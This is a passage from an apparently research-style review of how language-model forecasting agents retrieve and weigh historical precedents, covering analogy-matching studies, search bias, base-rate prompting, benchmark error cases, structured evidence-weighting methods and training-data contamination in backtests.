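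These few selected examples show how much the problem could matter, but not how often it occurs. The fall of the Bastille helped bring down a monarchy, whereas the Nazis used the Reichstag fire as a reason to suspend civil liberties, so a forecaster who started from the Bastille would expect a very different outcome from one who started from the Reichstag fire. Forecasting questions usually have neutral wording, but the news articles that an agent reads may not. One easy safeguard is to have the model describe the target case in several ways, including from each side's point of view, and pool the precedents it retrieves for each description.

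### GPT-4 and the business students

In the other direct test, Puranam and colleagues gave 199 master's students and GPT-4 two stories and two business problems. The first story, the tumour puzzle with its solution, had the same structure as a supply-chain problem. The second story and problem both involved survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be seen. The researchers ran GPT-4 60 times. They sometimes hinted that a story might help, without saying which one.

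They scored the matches between stories and problems by recall and precision. Recall is the share of correct matches that someone finds, and precision is the share of their proposed matches that are correct. Suppose ten past cases are relevant to a forecast. A model that lists 40 cases, including all ten, has 100% recall and 25% precision. A person who lists four cases, all relevant, has 40% recall and 100% precision.

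The students matched stories to problems more accurately overall than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 almost never missed a correct match but often proposed wrong ones, usually because the story and the problem were similar on the surface. The students seldom proposed a wrong match but often missed the correct one, and their mistakes more often came from misreading the causal pattern they were trying to match.

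GPT-4 nevertheless solved the problems more often than the students did, possibly because the tumour problem has been famous in psychology since 1980. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included discussions of it, so the model may not have needed the story to solve it.

The experiment is weak evidence about retrieval in forecasting. GPT-4 was given both stories, so it didn't have to remember anything. Two stories and two problems make only four pairings, and a model that accepted all of them would have perfect recall and 50% precision. Running one model 60 times on the same two problems shows how consistent it is, but little about how well it would do on other problems. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and models have become much better at reasoning since then, so their precision may have improved too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the kind of screening that GPT-4 did badly when it argued that the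 12-day war of June 2025 was no longer a good guide to Iran's behaviour.

How much low precision harms a forecast depends on how well the forecaster weighs the precedents. In the earlier example of five precedents, the similarity-weighted forecast was 54%. Suppose a model adds a sixth case that only looks relevant, and the forecaster rates its similarity 0.8, as high as the closest real precedent. The forecast falls to 41% if that case ended in no and rises to 66% if it ended in yes. If the forecaster recognizes that it isn't relevant and rates it 0.1, the forecast stays between 52% and 56%. A long list of candidates therefore does little harm if the forecaster rates them well, while a short list can leave out the best one. This is the reasoning behind Puranam and colleagues' suggestion that AI should generate analogies and people should evaluate them.

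The suggestion assumes that someone evaluates the candidates. A forecasting agent working alone has to rate its own. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the cases a model retrieves affect what it decides, in tests of six Claude and GPT models.

### What search tools return

A forecasting agent can search for precedents as well as remember them, but search tools have their own bias, towards documents on the same subject as the query. The simplest tools match words. Others use embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The tool then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's, usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as directions in space. Embeddings can match "physician" with "doctor", which word matching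 cannot. But a text's overall meaning depends mostly on its subject, so an embedding of an article about AI legislation will be closest to those of other articles about AI legislation.

Someone who searches for "Will Congress pass an AI safety law?" will find plenty of news about AI bills but probably nothing about the 1977 bills on recombinant DNA. Those bills are easy to find by searching for "recombinant DNA", but the searcher has to think of the precedent first. For structurally similar cases in distant fields, models mostly use search to check and add detail to what they remember.

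The results from *Past Meets Present* are consistent with a tendency to favor events on similar topics, and not only when using embeddings. On the 160 events without a standard answer, GPT-4 rated every method's analogies more similar in topic than in background, process or result. The nearest matches averaged 3.29 for topic and 2.99 for result, and GPT-3.5's self-reflection answers averaged 3.52 and 3.13.

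Agents also tend to search recent material when they forecast. *RAP* (2026) asked agents to judge how researchers' attention to different topics had already changed and, in a separate task, to predict how it would change. Searching helped less with the predictions. When predicting, all four models drew a larger share of their search results from the preceding six months, and three found fewer distinct papers.

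Recent evidence is necessary for adjusting a forecast, and the newest papers may well be the best guide to what researchers will do next. But an agent that favors recent sources on a question about legislation will miss nearly everything that happened in the 1970s, and it may treat a short recent run of events as the whole reference class. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, describes Claude Opus 4.6 agents that relied too heavily on past patterns. In one case, the pattern was that the EU had amended its Iran nuclear sanctions every two or three months during 2025.

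#### Searching by structure

One remedy is to make the model write down the structure of the target case before it searches. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that could be adapted for this. The prompt gives a model a proposed solution to a scientific problem and asks which things in one field correspond to which things in the other, and what pattern of relations the two fields share. For the AI law, the correspondences with recombinant DNA might be:

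| Recombinant DNA, 1976–1978 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Molecular biologists who warned about their own experiments | AI developers who warn about their own models |
| City and state rules on laboratories | State AI laws |
| Members of Congress who trusted scientists or local governments | Members who prefer light regulation |
| NIH guidelines, backed by the threat of losing grants | No clear equivalent |

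In both cases, experts raise an alarm, local governments act first, and Congress then has to decide whether to replace their rules. A search for that pattern, without the words "AI" or "DNA", could find other industries where local rules came before federal ones. The row with no equivalent is also useful because it shows a difference the forecaster has to adjust for.

The prompt doesn't count a solution from the same field as an analogy and instructs the model to return an empty list in that case. That makes sense for stimulating scientific creativity, but a forecaster should remove the instruction because the closest causal match may come from the same field. Like the penalty for shared words in *Past Meets Present*, it favors distant analogies. Developers can also build the search tool around analogies, as *Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine* (2022) did for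 scientific papers. Forecasters would need a similar tool for news archives and legislative records.

#### When the question defines the precedents

For ForecastBench's dataset questions, a system can count past periods instead of searching for precedents. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason* (2026) describes a "historical analog" forecaster that does this for economic statistics and share prices. The forecaster blends the fraction of past periods in which the value rose with a neutral starting probability, and adjusts slightly for how high or low the current value is by historical standards. It uses only observations dated on or before the forecast's due date, which prevents leakage from later data.

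The forecaster uses a default probability when it has fewer than 20 past outcomes. Five biomedical precedents would therefore be too few for the AI law.

### How reliable is a model's history?

Even when a model recalls the right precedent, it may misremember how it ended. In the same five-precedent example, leaving out the closest precedent gave a forecast of 31%, but including it with its outcome wrongly recorded as no would give 21%. Getting the outcome wrong can therefore hurt the forecast more than missing the case. Checking Wikipedia confirms that an event took place, but a model can still confuse a bill that passed one house of Congress with a bill that became law.

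The newest evidence of how well models know history comes from historians who have used them in their own research. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, tried GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on unsolved historical problems, including tracing alchemical knowledge and decoding 17th-century letters. Breen expects that groups of historians working with these models would produce many advances, and says this was not true as recently as 2025. Humphries (2026), in *The Implications of Fast History*, goes further, arguing that GPT-6.2 Astra is increasingly able to do a professional's historical research from beginning to end. Humphries based this on a single example, and some readers objected that it did not represent what historians do.

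In both accounts, a historian picked the tasks and checked the results. The accounts show what the models can achieve with good sources and expert supervision, but not how often they get an ordinary fact wrong when nobody checks. A forecaster needs to know that error rate, particularly for the obscure episodes that a search by structure would turn up. Famous events appear in thousands of texts, so a model has had many chances to learn how they ended, but a failed bill from 1977 may appear in only a handful.

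According to Breen, AI models do best on problems where the records are digitised and accessible and somebody can clearly prove or disprove the answer. The outcome of a past bill usually meets both conditions, so an agent should look it up even if the model seems to remember it. A forecaster must also judge whether that bill is a good precedent for an AI law, which meets neither condition because nobody can prove it from the records. A model that is excellent at archival research could still judge this poorly.

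### Do the retrieved precedents predict anything?

Most tests of analogies measure resemblance. *Past Meets Present* relied on GPT-4's ratings and human rankings, and Puranam and colleagues decided in advance which story matched which problem. *AnaloBench* (2024) tests whether a model can identify longer and more abstract analogies. A forecaster, however, needs a precedent whose outcome helps predict the outcome of the target case. Two events can resemble each other closely and still end differently, and expert judges can agree that an analogy is apt even if it has no predictive value.

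*Past Meets Present* comes close to measuring this because one of its four ratings compares the results of the two events. But the models chose analogies for finished events and could use the results in choosing. Process and result together carry 73% of the weight in the score. A forecaster knows only part of the process and can't yet know the result, so the models had information that a forecaster would lack on the ratings that make up most of the score.

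A small change would turn the study into a forecasting test. Researchers could remove the result from each description, ask the model for a precedent, and check whether the two events ended the same way. The right baseline is the match rate for randomly chosen events of the same type, because outcomes often match by chance. If 30% of the events in a set ended in yes, a random precedent from that set would match the target's outcome 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A model whose precedents match 60% of the time is therefore only slightly better than chance, even if its analogies sound apt.

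Event graphs can be used to test whether retrieved precedents help a language model predict events. An event graph stores events as dated links between actors, recording for example that one government condemned another in May and negotiated with it in June. A system can find earlier sequences that resemble the latest one and show them to the model, along with what happened next. The model then predicts the next link, and researchers compare its prediction with the actual event. They can repeat this for thousands of events in a graph. However, a sequence of visits and negotiations contains little information about why the governments acted. Many of the questions, such as which country a minister will visit next, can also be answered from the actors' usual behavior, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the system has found cases with the same causes.

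The contribution of precedents to a forecast is harder to measure when an agent searches freely. Zhang, Abbood and colleagues (2025) note in *The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting* that agents which alternate between reasoning and searching improve event forecasts, but each prediction costs more and is difficult to trace to the information that contributed to it. An agent may find a good precedent and an informative news report in the same run, and we cannot tell from its final probability which one it used.

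To avoid contamination, any such test would need target events from after the model's training cutoff and precedents from before it. None of the 160 events from Google Arts and Culture would be safe to use with a current model.

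## Do language models weigh precedents well?

Language models weigh precedents unevenly. When a search turns up strong new evidence, they usually move their forecasts in the right direction. But they sometimes stick to a pattern after its cause has gone, or give one news report more weight than a long record. Telling a model to use base rates barely helps. Having it judge each piece of evidence separately and then combining the judgments with a formula looks more promising, though the method's developers ran the main test of it.

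### Telling a model to use base rates

The easiest way to make a model use precedents is to ask it to in the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Without a search tool, the models answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after their training cutoffs. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of 37 other prompts added one idea, such as asking the model to reason step by step or offering it a tip.

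Several of the ideas concerned past cases. The base-rate prompt asked "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and told the model to start from the answer and adjust it, which is close to Kahneman's advice. The frequency prompt asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. These are some of the results, where a negative change is an improvement:

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
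|---|---|
| Frequency in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Analogical reasoning | −0.002 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

The models' average Brier scores lay between 0.208 and 0.227, so a gain of 0.011 is about 5%. Neither the base-rate gain nor the frequency gain passed the researchers' main statistical test, which accounts for forecasts on the same question tending to succeed or fail together. Both passed a simpler test that treats nearly 400 forecasts as independent, although they came from only 100 questions. The base-rate prompt also did no better than telling the model to reason step by step, so its small gain may have come from longer reasoning rather than from the use of precedents.

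The Bayesian prompt encouraged models to start from a prior probability and update it on the evidence. In principle this is the right way to combine a base rate with the facts of a case, but here it clearly made forecasts worse. Forecasts made with it averaged 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control prompt. Bolder forecasts are penalized more when they are wrong, and the models had no new information to justify being bolder. Boldness is probably not the whole explanation, because the step-by-step prompt also produced bolder forecasts but slightly better scores.

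In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more successful prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining the base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning did not change the score, and no combination was reliably better than the control. This is discouraging because the study reused the same 100 questions, which should have favoured prompts that had already done well on them. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asks for odds conditional on related events, made the score worse by 0.023.

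This is likely because a model without search, like the students who imagined 100 similar disputes, has no real cases to count. A model that can look up cases might gain more from the same advice.

### What successful bot builders do

Metaculus surveyed the developers in its Fall 2025 bot tournament about how they built their systems. Of the 39 who responded, 29 had won prize money. Among these winners, calculating base rates explicitly had a correlation of 0.38 with a bot's score (p = 0.032). The practice was more common among the top 15 winners (40%) than among the other winners (7%), but those percentages represent only about six bots and one bot. Developers also reported whether their bots looked up similar questions that had already resolved, the closest the survey came to measuring retrieval of precedents. Ten winners (34%) did this and none of the ten non-winners did, but among winners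 it made little difference to the ranking.

These figures cannot show that either practice improves forecasts, because developers chose their own methods. Those who calculated base rates may also have had more skill, time or money. Winners, for example, made a median of about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for non-winners. Developers also described their own systems, so they may have used different standards for what counts as a rigorous base rate.

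The base-rate result did not recur in the next survey. In Spring 2026, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.02 between using explicit base rates and scores across 41 bots. Checking similar questions or markets had a correlation of 0.34 with scores, but it was one of 33 features tested, enough for one or two to appear significant by chance. None remained significant after Metaculus corrected for this. Because the spring question also covered checking prediction markets, some bots may have benefited from seeing a crowd's current forecast rather than from past cases.

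Testing whether base rates help requires running the same bot on the same questions with and without the base-rate step. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison for prompts alone and found a small gain.

### Separating research from judgment

An agent can forecast badly because it found poor evidence or because it misjudged good evidence. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a backtest, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), that helps to tell these apart. It has 1,417 questions that people could have asked in October 2025 and that resolved by the end of that year. About a quarter concern regulation and policy, and others cover court cases, diplomacy and markets. Agents search a frozen corpus of about 15 million documents instead of the live web, so researchers can rerun the agents later with the same information.

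Liptay and colleagues first let four agents do their own research. They then gave the same four models identical research summaries, with no search tool. These are the Brier scores:

| Model | Own research | Same summaries for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best agent, but Gemini did better than Opus when all the models had the same evidence. Opus's lead therefore came mainly from its research. This comparison doesn't fully separate research from weighing evidence, because whoever writes a summary of the evidence has already decided which facts matter.

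The experiment also suggests that advice helps in some setups but not others. Gemini's score on the summaries improved from 0.141 to 0.129 when the researchers replaced a short instruction with a longer prompt containing forecasting tips. This gain was as large as the one from the base-rate prompt in the 2025 study, and unlike that one, it was statistically clear. The tips made no difference to the Opus agent, which scored 0.131 with or without them. The researchers tested the tips together, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's gain came from advice about past cases.

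A model can judge the same question quite differently from one run to the next. In eight runs on each of 200 difficult questions, the Opus agent gave forecasts on both sides of 50% for 38% of the questions. Averaging helps with this inconsistency, and the mean forecast of four agents scored 0.125, better than any of the four alone. But averaging can't correct a mistake that every run makes, and the agents make some mistakes of this kind with historical patterns.

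### Patterns that had stopped

*History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, by FutureSearch, the company that built BTF-2, describes three such mistakes by the Opus agent. The first is about EU sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. The EU Council had amended them in February, April, July and September 2025, and two runs of the agent each gave a 95% chance of another amendment between 15 October and 31 December. The next amendment came in March 2026.

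The September amendment was a complete overhaul, timed for a mid-October deadline that the earlier changes had been leading up to. After that, the Council had no pressing reason to act again. The agent had found all this and noted that the overhaul might reduce the need for further action, but it dismissed the point because a pause of several months would break the established pattern.

A 95% forecast of something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.95², or 0.9025, about seven times the agent's average. The pattern alone didn't justify so much confidence. The three gaps between the four amendments were all about three months or less, so Laplace's rule gives a (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, chance that the next gap would be as short. Forecasting 80% would have scored 0.64. A forecaster who also noticed that the deadline had removed the reason for further amendments might have said 40% and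 scored 0.16. On these figures, about a third of the avoidable error came from relying too heavily on a tiny reference class, and the rest came from not adjusting for what had changed.

The agent also gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value between mid-October and the end of 2025. The peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, shortly before a midterm election in which the incumbent was ahead. The election went as expected, the peso rose about 10% the next day, and it ended the period about 5% down. The forecast scored 0.72. The agent had treated a few days of panic as a trend, although emerging-market currencies usually strengthen after an election result that investors like.

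The third forecast gave only a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because no mayoral election since 2001 had reached that number. About 2.2 million voted, so the forecast scored 0.56. The earlier races had been uncompetitive, while this one had an independent candidate who was trying to mobilise voters shut out of the closed primaries. Turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections. Competitive races would have been a better reference class than New York mayoral races.

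These cases show how an agent can trust a pattern too much, but they are weak evidence that agents generally do. Their author found them by looking through failed forecasts, which leaves out the cases where the agent trusted a pattern and it held. Suppose an agent gives each of twenty patterns a 95% chance of continuing, and nineteen continue. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet a search of its failures would still find one that looks like too much trust in a pattern. FutureSearch's author reports seeing this error more often than agents trusting patterns too little, but gives no counts.

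Liptay and colleagues reviewed the failures more systematically. They took the 5% of questions on which the Opus agent scored worst and the 5% on which it trailed a stronger FutureSearch system by the most, 130 questions in all. Among other things, the stronger system averages several runs and corrects for known biases. It also made its forecasts without knowing the outcomes, so the comparison helps separate avoidable mistakes from bad luck.

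Expert human forecasters found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130. In one type, the agent applied a base rate too strictly after something had disrupted the process behind it. In another, it reasoned its way to a good forecast and then retreated to a more conservative prior. The experts confirmed that FutureSearch's error is real, but they found the agents' main weakness was in judging people and institutions, such as what incentives leaders face and whether they will do what they say.

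### Correct evidence, wrong case

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a backtest called FABENCH. It has 287 questions on nine subjects, all posed as of 1 July 2026. Eight models answered them without tools, with a search of archived news, with a web search that screens out later pages, and with both searches. Search improved every model's score. With both searches, the average improvement was 3.4 points on the Brier Index. Models that read more pages gained more.

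Wang and colleagues then looked at individual questions, counting one as a failure if the models' average Brier score on it was above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Search turned 41 failures into successes but 11 successes into failures. The models failed on another 76 questions with or without search.

One of the corrected questions asked whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July. Without tools, the models extrapolated from a long series of holds and gave a 60% to 83% chance of another. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote, that inflation was accelerating, and that the governor had given guidance on future rates. Every model lowered its forecast to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate. A model that moved from 83% to 30% would have cut its squared error from 0.69 to 0.09. So models can abandon a pattern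 when they find good evidence that conditions have changed, although the Opus agent kept to the pattern on the EU sanctions question despite having comparable evidence.

Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of error in the failures. In the first, models trusted a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement. The question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight for its Gaganyaan programme by mid-September. Using archived news, every model put the chance of a launch at 40% or less. With web search, four models raised it to between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a ground station's time window that had circulated on social media, although the head of the programme had more recently said the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later. The agency did not launch by the deadline.

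In the second case, the public consensus was wrong. Models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, in line with industry forecasts. It earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. The models that found pessimistic forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes. That was not clearly a mistake, since weighing the evidence better might not have helped.

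The third error matters most for forecasting from precedents. One question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September. Models read that a gold Trump coin would take months to produce and applied that timetable to all Trump coins. After searching, none gave the release more than a 35% chance. The Mint then put out a $1 coin on a fast track. The gold coin's timetable was correct and came from an authoritative source, but it didn't apply to the $1 coin. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it matched business problems to stories that resembled them only on the surface. The coin question is partly unfair to the models because the Mint had not announced the fast track, so no search could have found it. But they could still have allowed for the possibility that different coins have different timetables.

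These examples come from eight questions that the researchers traced in detail, so they are weak evidence of how common each error is. Wang and colleagues also compared 1,308 sets of three forecasts, one made with both kinds of search and two made with one kind each. If models could tell which evidence deserved more weight, their forecasts with both kinds should usually be better than their forecasts with either alone. The forecast made with both was better than the other two 32% of the time, in between 36% of the time, and worse than both 32% of the time. An independent third attempt would land in each position about a third of the time. The two kinds of search may have found much the same information, leaving the models little to choose between, but the models showed no sign of picking the better source.

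### Making the weights explicit

Two systems from 2026 change how an agent gets from its evidence to a probability, the step that readers usually cannot follow.

#### A running record

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes BLF (Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster), an agent that revises a running record of its probability and evidence as it searches. Murphy tested BLF on 400 ForecastBench questions as a backtest, then removed one part at a time to see how much each contributed. This is an ablation study. The first row shows BLF without market prices:

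| Version | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| BLF | 69.4 |
| Without the running record | 66.4 |
| All searches at once, then a single forecast | 65.3 |
| Without search | 64.9 |

In the ablation, keeping an organised record of the evidence contributed 3.0 points, almost two-thirds as much as the 4.6 points from search. This doesn't show that the model weighed the evidence correctly, because it still picks the probability at each step and nobody knows what probability the evidence justified.

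Murphy also tried giving the model a base rate. For questions built from statistics, such as whether a share price will rise, this was how often similar questions from the same source had resolved yes. It made almost no difference to BLF, which could find better figures by searching. But it lowered the score of a model without tools on these questions from 59.8 to 51.9, barely above the score for always answering 50%. The comparison was fair and covered many questions, and it shows the model relying too much on a reference class, since the rate described a broad type of question and not the particular one.

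#### One piece of evidence at a time

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final judgment to software instead of the model. The model rates how strongly each document supports each possible outcome, without seeing the other documents. The software converts these ratings into likelihoods, which are the chances of finding that evidence under each outcome, and combines them with a base rate using Bayes' rule.

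For a yes-or-no question, this means multiplying odds. Suppose the base rate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). One report is three times as likely to appear if the answer is yes, and another is half as likely. The new odds are 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. If a second article merely repeats the first report and the system counts it as new evidence, the odds rise to 1.125 and the probability to 53%. Double counting distorts the forecast more here than in the similarity-weighted average, because each extra item in the same direction pushes the forecast nearer to certainty. LEAP therefore groups documents that share a source and keeps one from each group.

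Chen and colleagues compared several versions on one subset of their tasks, using the same evidence each time:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One prompt with all the evidence | 0.269 |
| One prompt with all the evidence and the base rate | 0.251 |
| LEAP without the base rate | 0.281 |
| LEAP | 0.206 |

This table gives better support for base rates than the prompt study does. Adding a base rate improved both methods, and without one LEAP did worse than simply asking the model. The base rates were specific to each question, which may explain why they helped when Murphy's broader rates did not. The system calculated them from a reliable numerical record where one existed, and otherwise the model usually estimated them before seeing any evidence.

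LEAP beat a single prompt given the same base rate by 0.045, more than twice the improvement from adding the base rate to the single prompt. Nearly all of this advantage remained when the researchers averaged two single-prompt answers so that both methods used similar amounts of computing. The advantage also grew as the time between forecast and outcome increased from 7 days to 60, which is encouraging for questions that take longer to resolve, such as whether Congress will pass a law.

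LEAP picked the right answer more often with all five models in the main test, but its Brier score was better for only three, slightly worse for one and practically tied for another. Most of the five were small, cheap models. Some of the tasks came from benchmarks that test web search rather than forecasting.

A model that judges each document alone can't notice when one fact changes what another means, and the study doesn't measure the effect of this. In the EU sanctions case, the September overhaul made the earlier amendments a poor guide to what would happen next. Such a model can record the amendments as evidence for yes and the overhaul as evidence for no, but it can't discount the amendments because of the overhaul. The structured analogies method avoids this problem because each expert rates similarity with the whole target case in mind.

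#### Drawing the causes

A forecaster should judge precedents by the causes they share with the target case, so it might help to make a model write those causes down. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents draw a graph of events and the causal links between them. The comparison used six models on 120 of the benchmark's 345 questions, leaving out any that a model might have learned about in training.

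Without search, models answered 58.7% of questions correctly, and 56.6% when they reasoned through a causal graph. Search raised accuracy to 68.8%, but adding a graph lowered it to 64.4%. Both drops are small enough that chance may explain them, but the results don't show a benefit from using a graph.

With search, the graphs also included only about 10% of the key events that the researchers had identified afterwards, under a strict rule that both the description and the date had to match closely. Correct forecasts came with better graphs, but that may be because easy questions have causes that are easier to find. Chi and colleagues conclude that agents can find relevant evidence and still fail to turn it into a good probability.

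### How much do models add to a base rate?

A model that weighs evidence well should beat a forecaster who always gives the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li and colleagues tested this on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, giving the models only the question, without search results or the market price. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting the overall share of yes outcomes scored about 0.216, so the Claude models improved on it by only 0.024 to 0.033. Of two smaller Qwen models, one did no better than the base rate and the other did worse.

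The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because nobody could have known the exact share of yes outcomes beforehand. But some questions resolved before the newer Claude models' training cutoffs, which could have helped those models.

Li and colleagues split the Brier score for Claude Opus into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. BTF-2 gives the same breakdown for the Opus 4.6 agent, which could search:

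| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus without search, Polymarket questions | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |
| Opus 4.6 agent with search, BTF-2 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.199 | 0.131 |

Uncertainty is the Brier score that a constant forecast at the base rate would get. Resolution removed about 16% of the uncertainty without search and about 37% with it. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of questions, but it fits the other evidence that models get most of their skill from current information. FABENCH's results for models released in 2026 also fit that evidence. The eight models scored between 50.3 and 55.0 on the Brier Index without tools, while always answering 62%, the share of its questions that resolved yes, would score 51.5.

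A single constant forecast for a whole set of questions uses a very crude reference class. Murphy used a better one for ForecastBench's statistical questions, the past rate for each source and type of question. This scored 58.3 on the Brier Index, while the full BLF system, with search, tools and a frontier model, scored 62.4. That is an improvement of about 0.03 in Brier score, which is a real gain, but past rates alone provide much of the accuracy on questions of this kind.

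### Too much or too little?

FutureSearch's cases suggest that models rely too much on the past. If they generally did, the agents would be badly calibrated, because events that broke a pattern would happen more often than forecast. The Opus agent's miscalibration on BTF-2 was only 0.005, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between its forecasts and the observed frequencies. But the agent could be well calibrated overall and still trust the past too much on some questions and too little on others, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

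There is at least one clear error in the other direction, in a case where a union's record was a better guide than its president's threat. In October 2025 Nigeria's university lecturers' union began a two-week warning strike. Its president said the next stage would be total. The Opus agent gave a 72% chance that the union would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week by the end of the year, and 75% on a second run. Liptay and colleagues report that their stronger system gave 30%, partly because the union usually allows the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December. The agent's first forecast scored 0.52 and the stronger system's 0.09.

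Results on BTF-3, the newest version of the benchmark, weakly suggest that such errors are common. On its 2,386 questions from late April and May 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, Opus 4.8 scored 0.132, and GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting scored 0.135. FutureSearch examined the questions on which Opus 5 beat the other models by the most. Most were about deadlines, and Opus 5 had correctly doubted that the event would happen in time, while the other models had expected too much to happen too soon, as Kahneman's textbook team did. Some of these questions may resemble the one about EU sanctions, where the past pattern itself favored a yes answer, so they may not all be cases of neglecting the past.

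The evidence best fits a bias that depends on what other information models have. They give the past too much weight when they have little else to go on. Without tools, they forecast that the Bank of Korea would hold its rate because it had been holding it, and Murphy's model followed a broad base rate that made its forecasts worse. Models give the past too little weight when they find something recent and specific, such as a union president's threat or a launch window on social media. The EU sanctions forecast is an exception, because the agent had the recent evidence but followed the past pattern instead.

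This explanation rests on a handful of cases, most of them chosen because a forecast had failed. The size of either bias is still unknown, because none of these studies changed only the precedents and measured how far the forecast moved. Someone using a model's forecast can still check for both errors. If the forecast relies on a past pattern, they can ask what caused the pattern and whether that cause is still there. If it relies on a recent announcement, they can ask how often similar announcements have led to anything.

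## How far do contamination and hindsight inflate apparent skill?

Contamination can cut a model's measured error by more than half, so a backtest on events the model has read about is weak evidence of its ability to forecast. Leakage through search usually does less damage, but it can still reverse a close comparison with human forecasters. In 2024 a widely read claim that a bot had matched the human crowd failed when another researcher retested it on newer questions. A similar claim from 2025 has held up better. Hindsight in choosing precedents is probably the hardest problem to detect, and nobody seems to have measured its size.

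### Outcomes memorised in training

To avoid contamination, researchers usually ask only about events after a model's training cutoff. But developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and do not promise that the training data contains nothing from after that date.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose stated training cutoff was October 2023, replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, in San Francisco. They do not count this as proof that the model had seen data from after its stated cutoff, because newspapers had discussed a possible meeting in October and the model could have guessed the date. They recommend leaving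 a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or testing only on events after the model's release.

These precautions leave few usable questions for the newest models, so some researchers have instead told models to ignore what they learned about events after a set date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the nine cutoffs, so every model could have read the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have read their outcomes. Without special instructions, the models did much better on the older questions. The researchers then told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

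The instruction closed 48% of the gap, so the 52% in the paper's abstract is the share that remained, not a difference in Brier score. The remaining gap was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three models trained to reason at length. The paper also gives a gap of 0.13, from average scores of 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. That is probably the gap without the instruction, although the paper labels it otherwise, because if a gap of about 0.07 is 52% of the original, the original was about 0.14.

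Even 0.07 is large. On Polymarket questions, Claude models without search beat the base rate by only about 0.03.

Metaculus users found the older questions about as hard as the newer ones, scoring 0.232 and 0.243 when only forecasts from the first two weeks of each question are counted. Stronger evidence comes from comparing two models on identical questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, trained on text up to about the end of that year, scored better (0.136) than GPT-5.1, which had a September cutoff (0.204). The two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known (0.23 and 0.21).

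The size of the remaining gap is less certain, because the researchers used the same pretend date, January 2023, for every question. The older questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, and the newer ones more than two years after it. The newer questions would be harder even for a model that kept perfectly to the pretend date, since it would have to forecast without knowing what happened in between.

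The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, where a gap of 0.111 remained. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn heavily reported events more thoroughly. Political questions are also where forecasters most need historical analogies.

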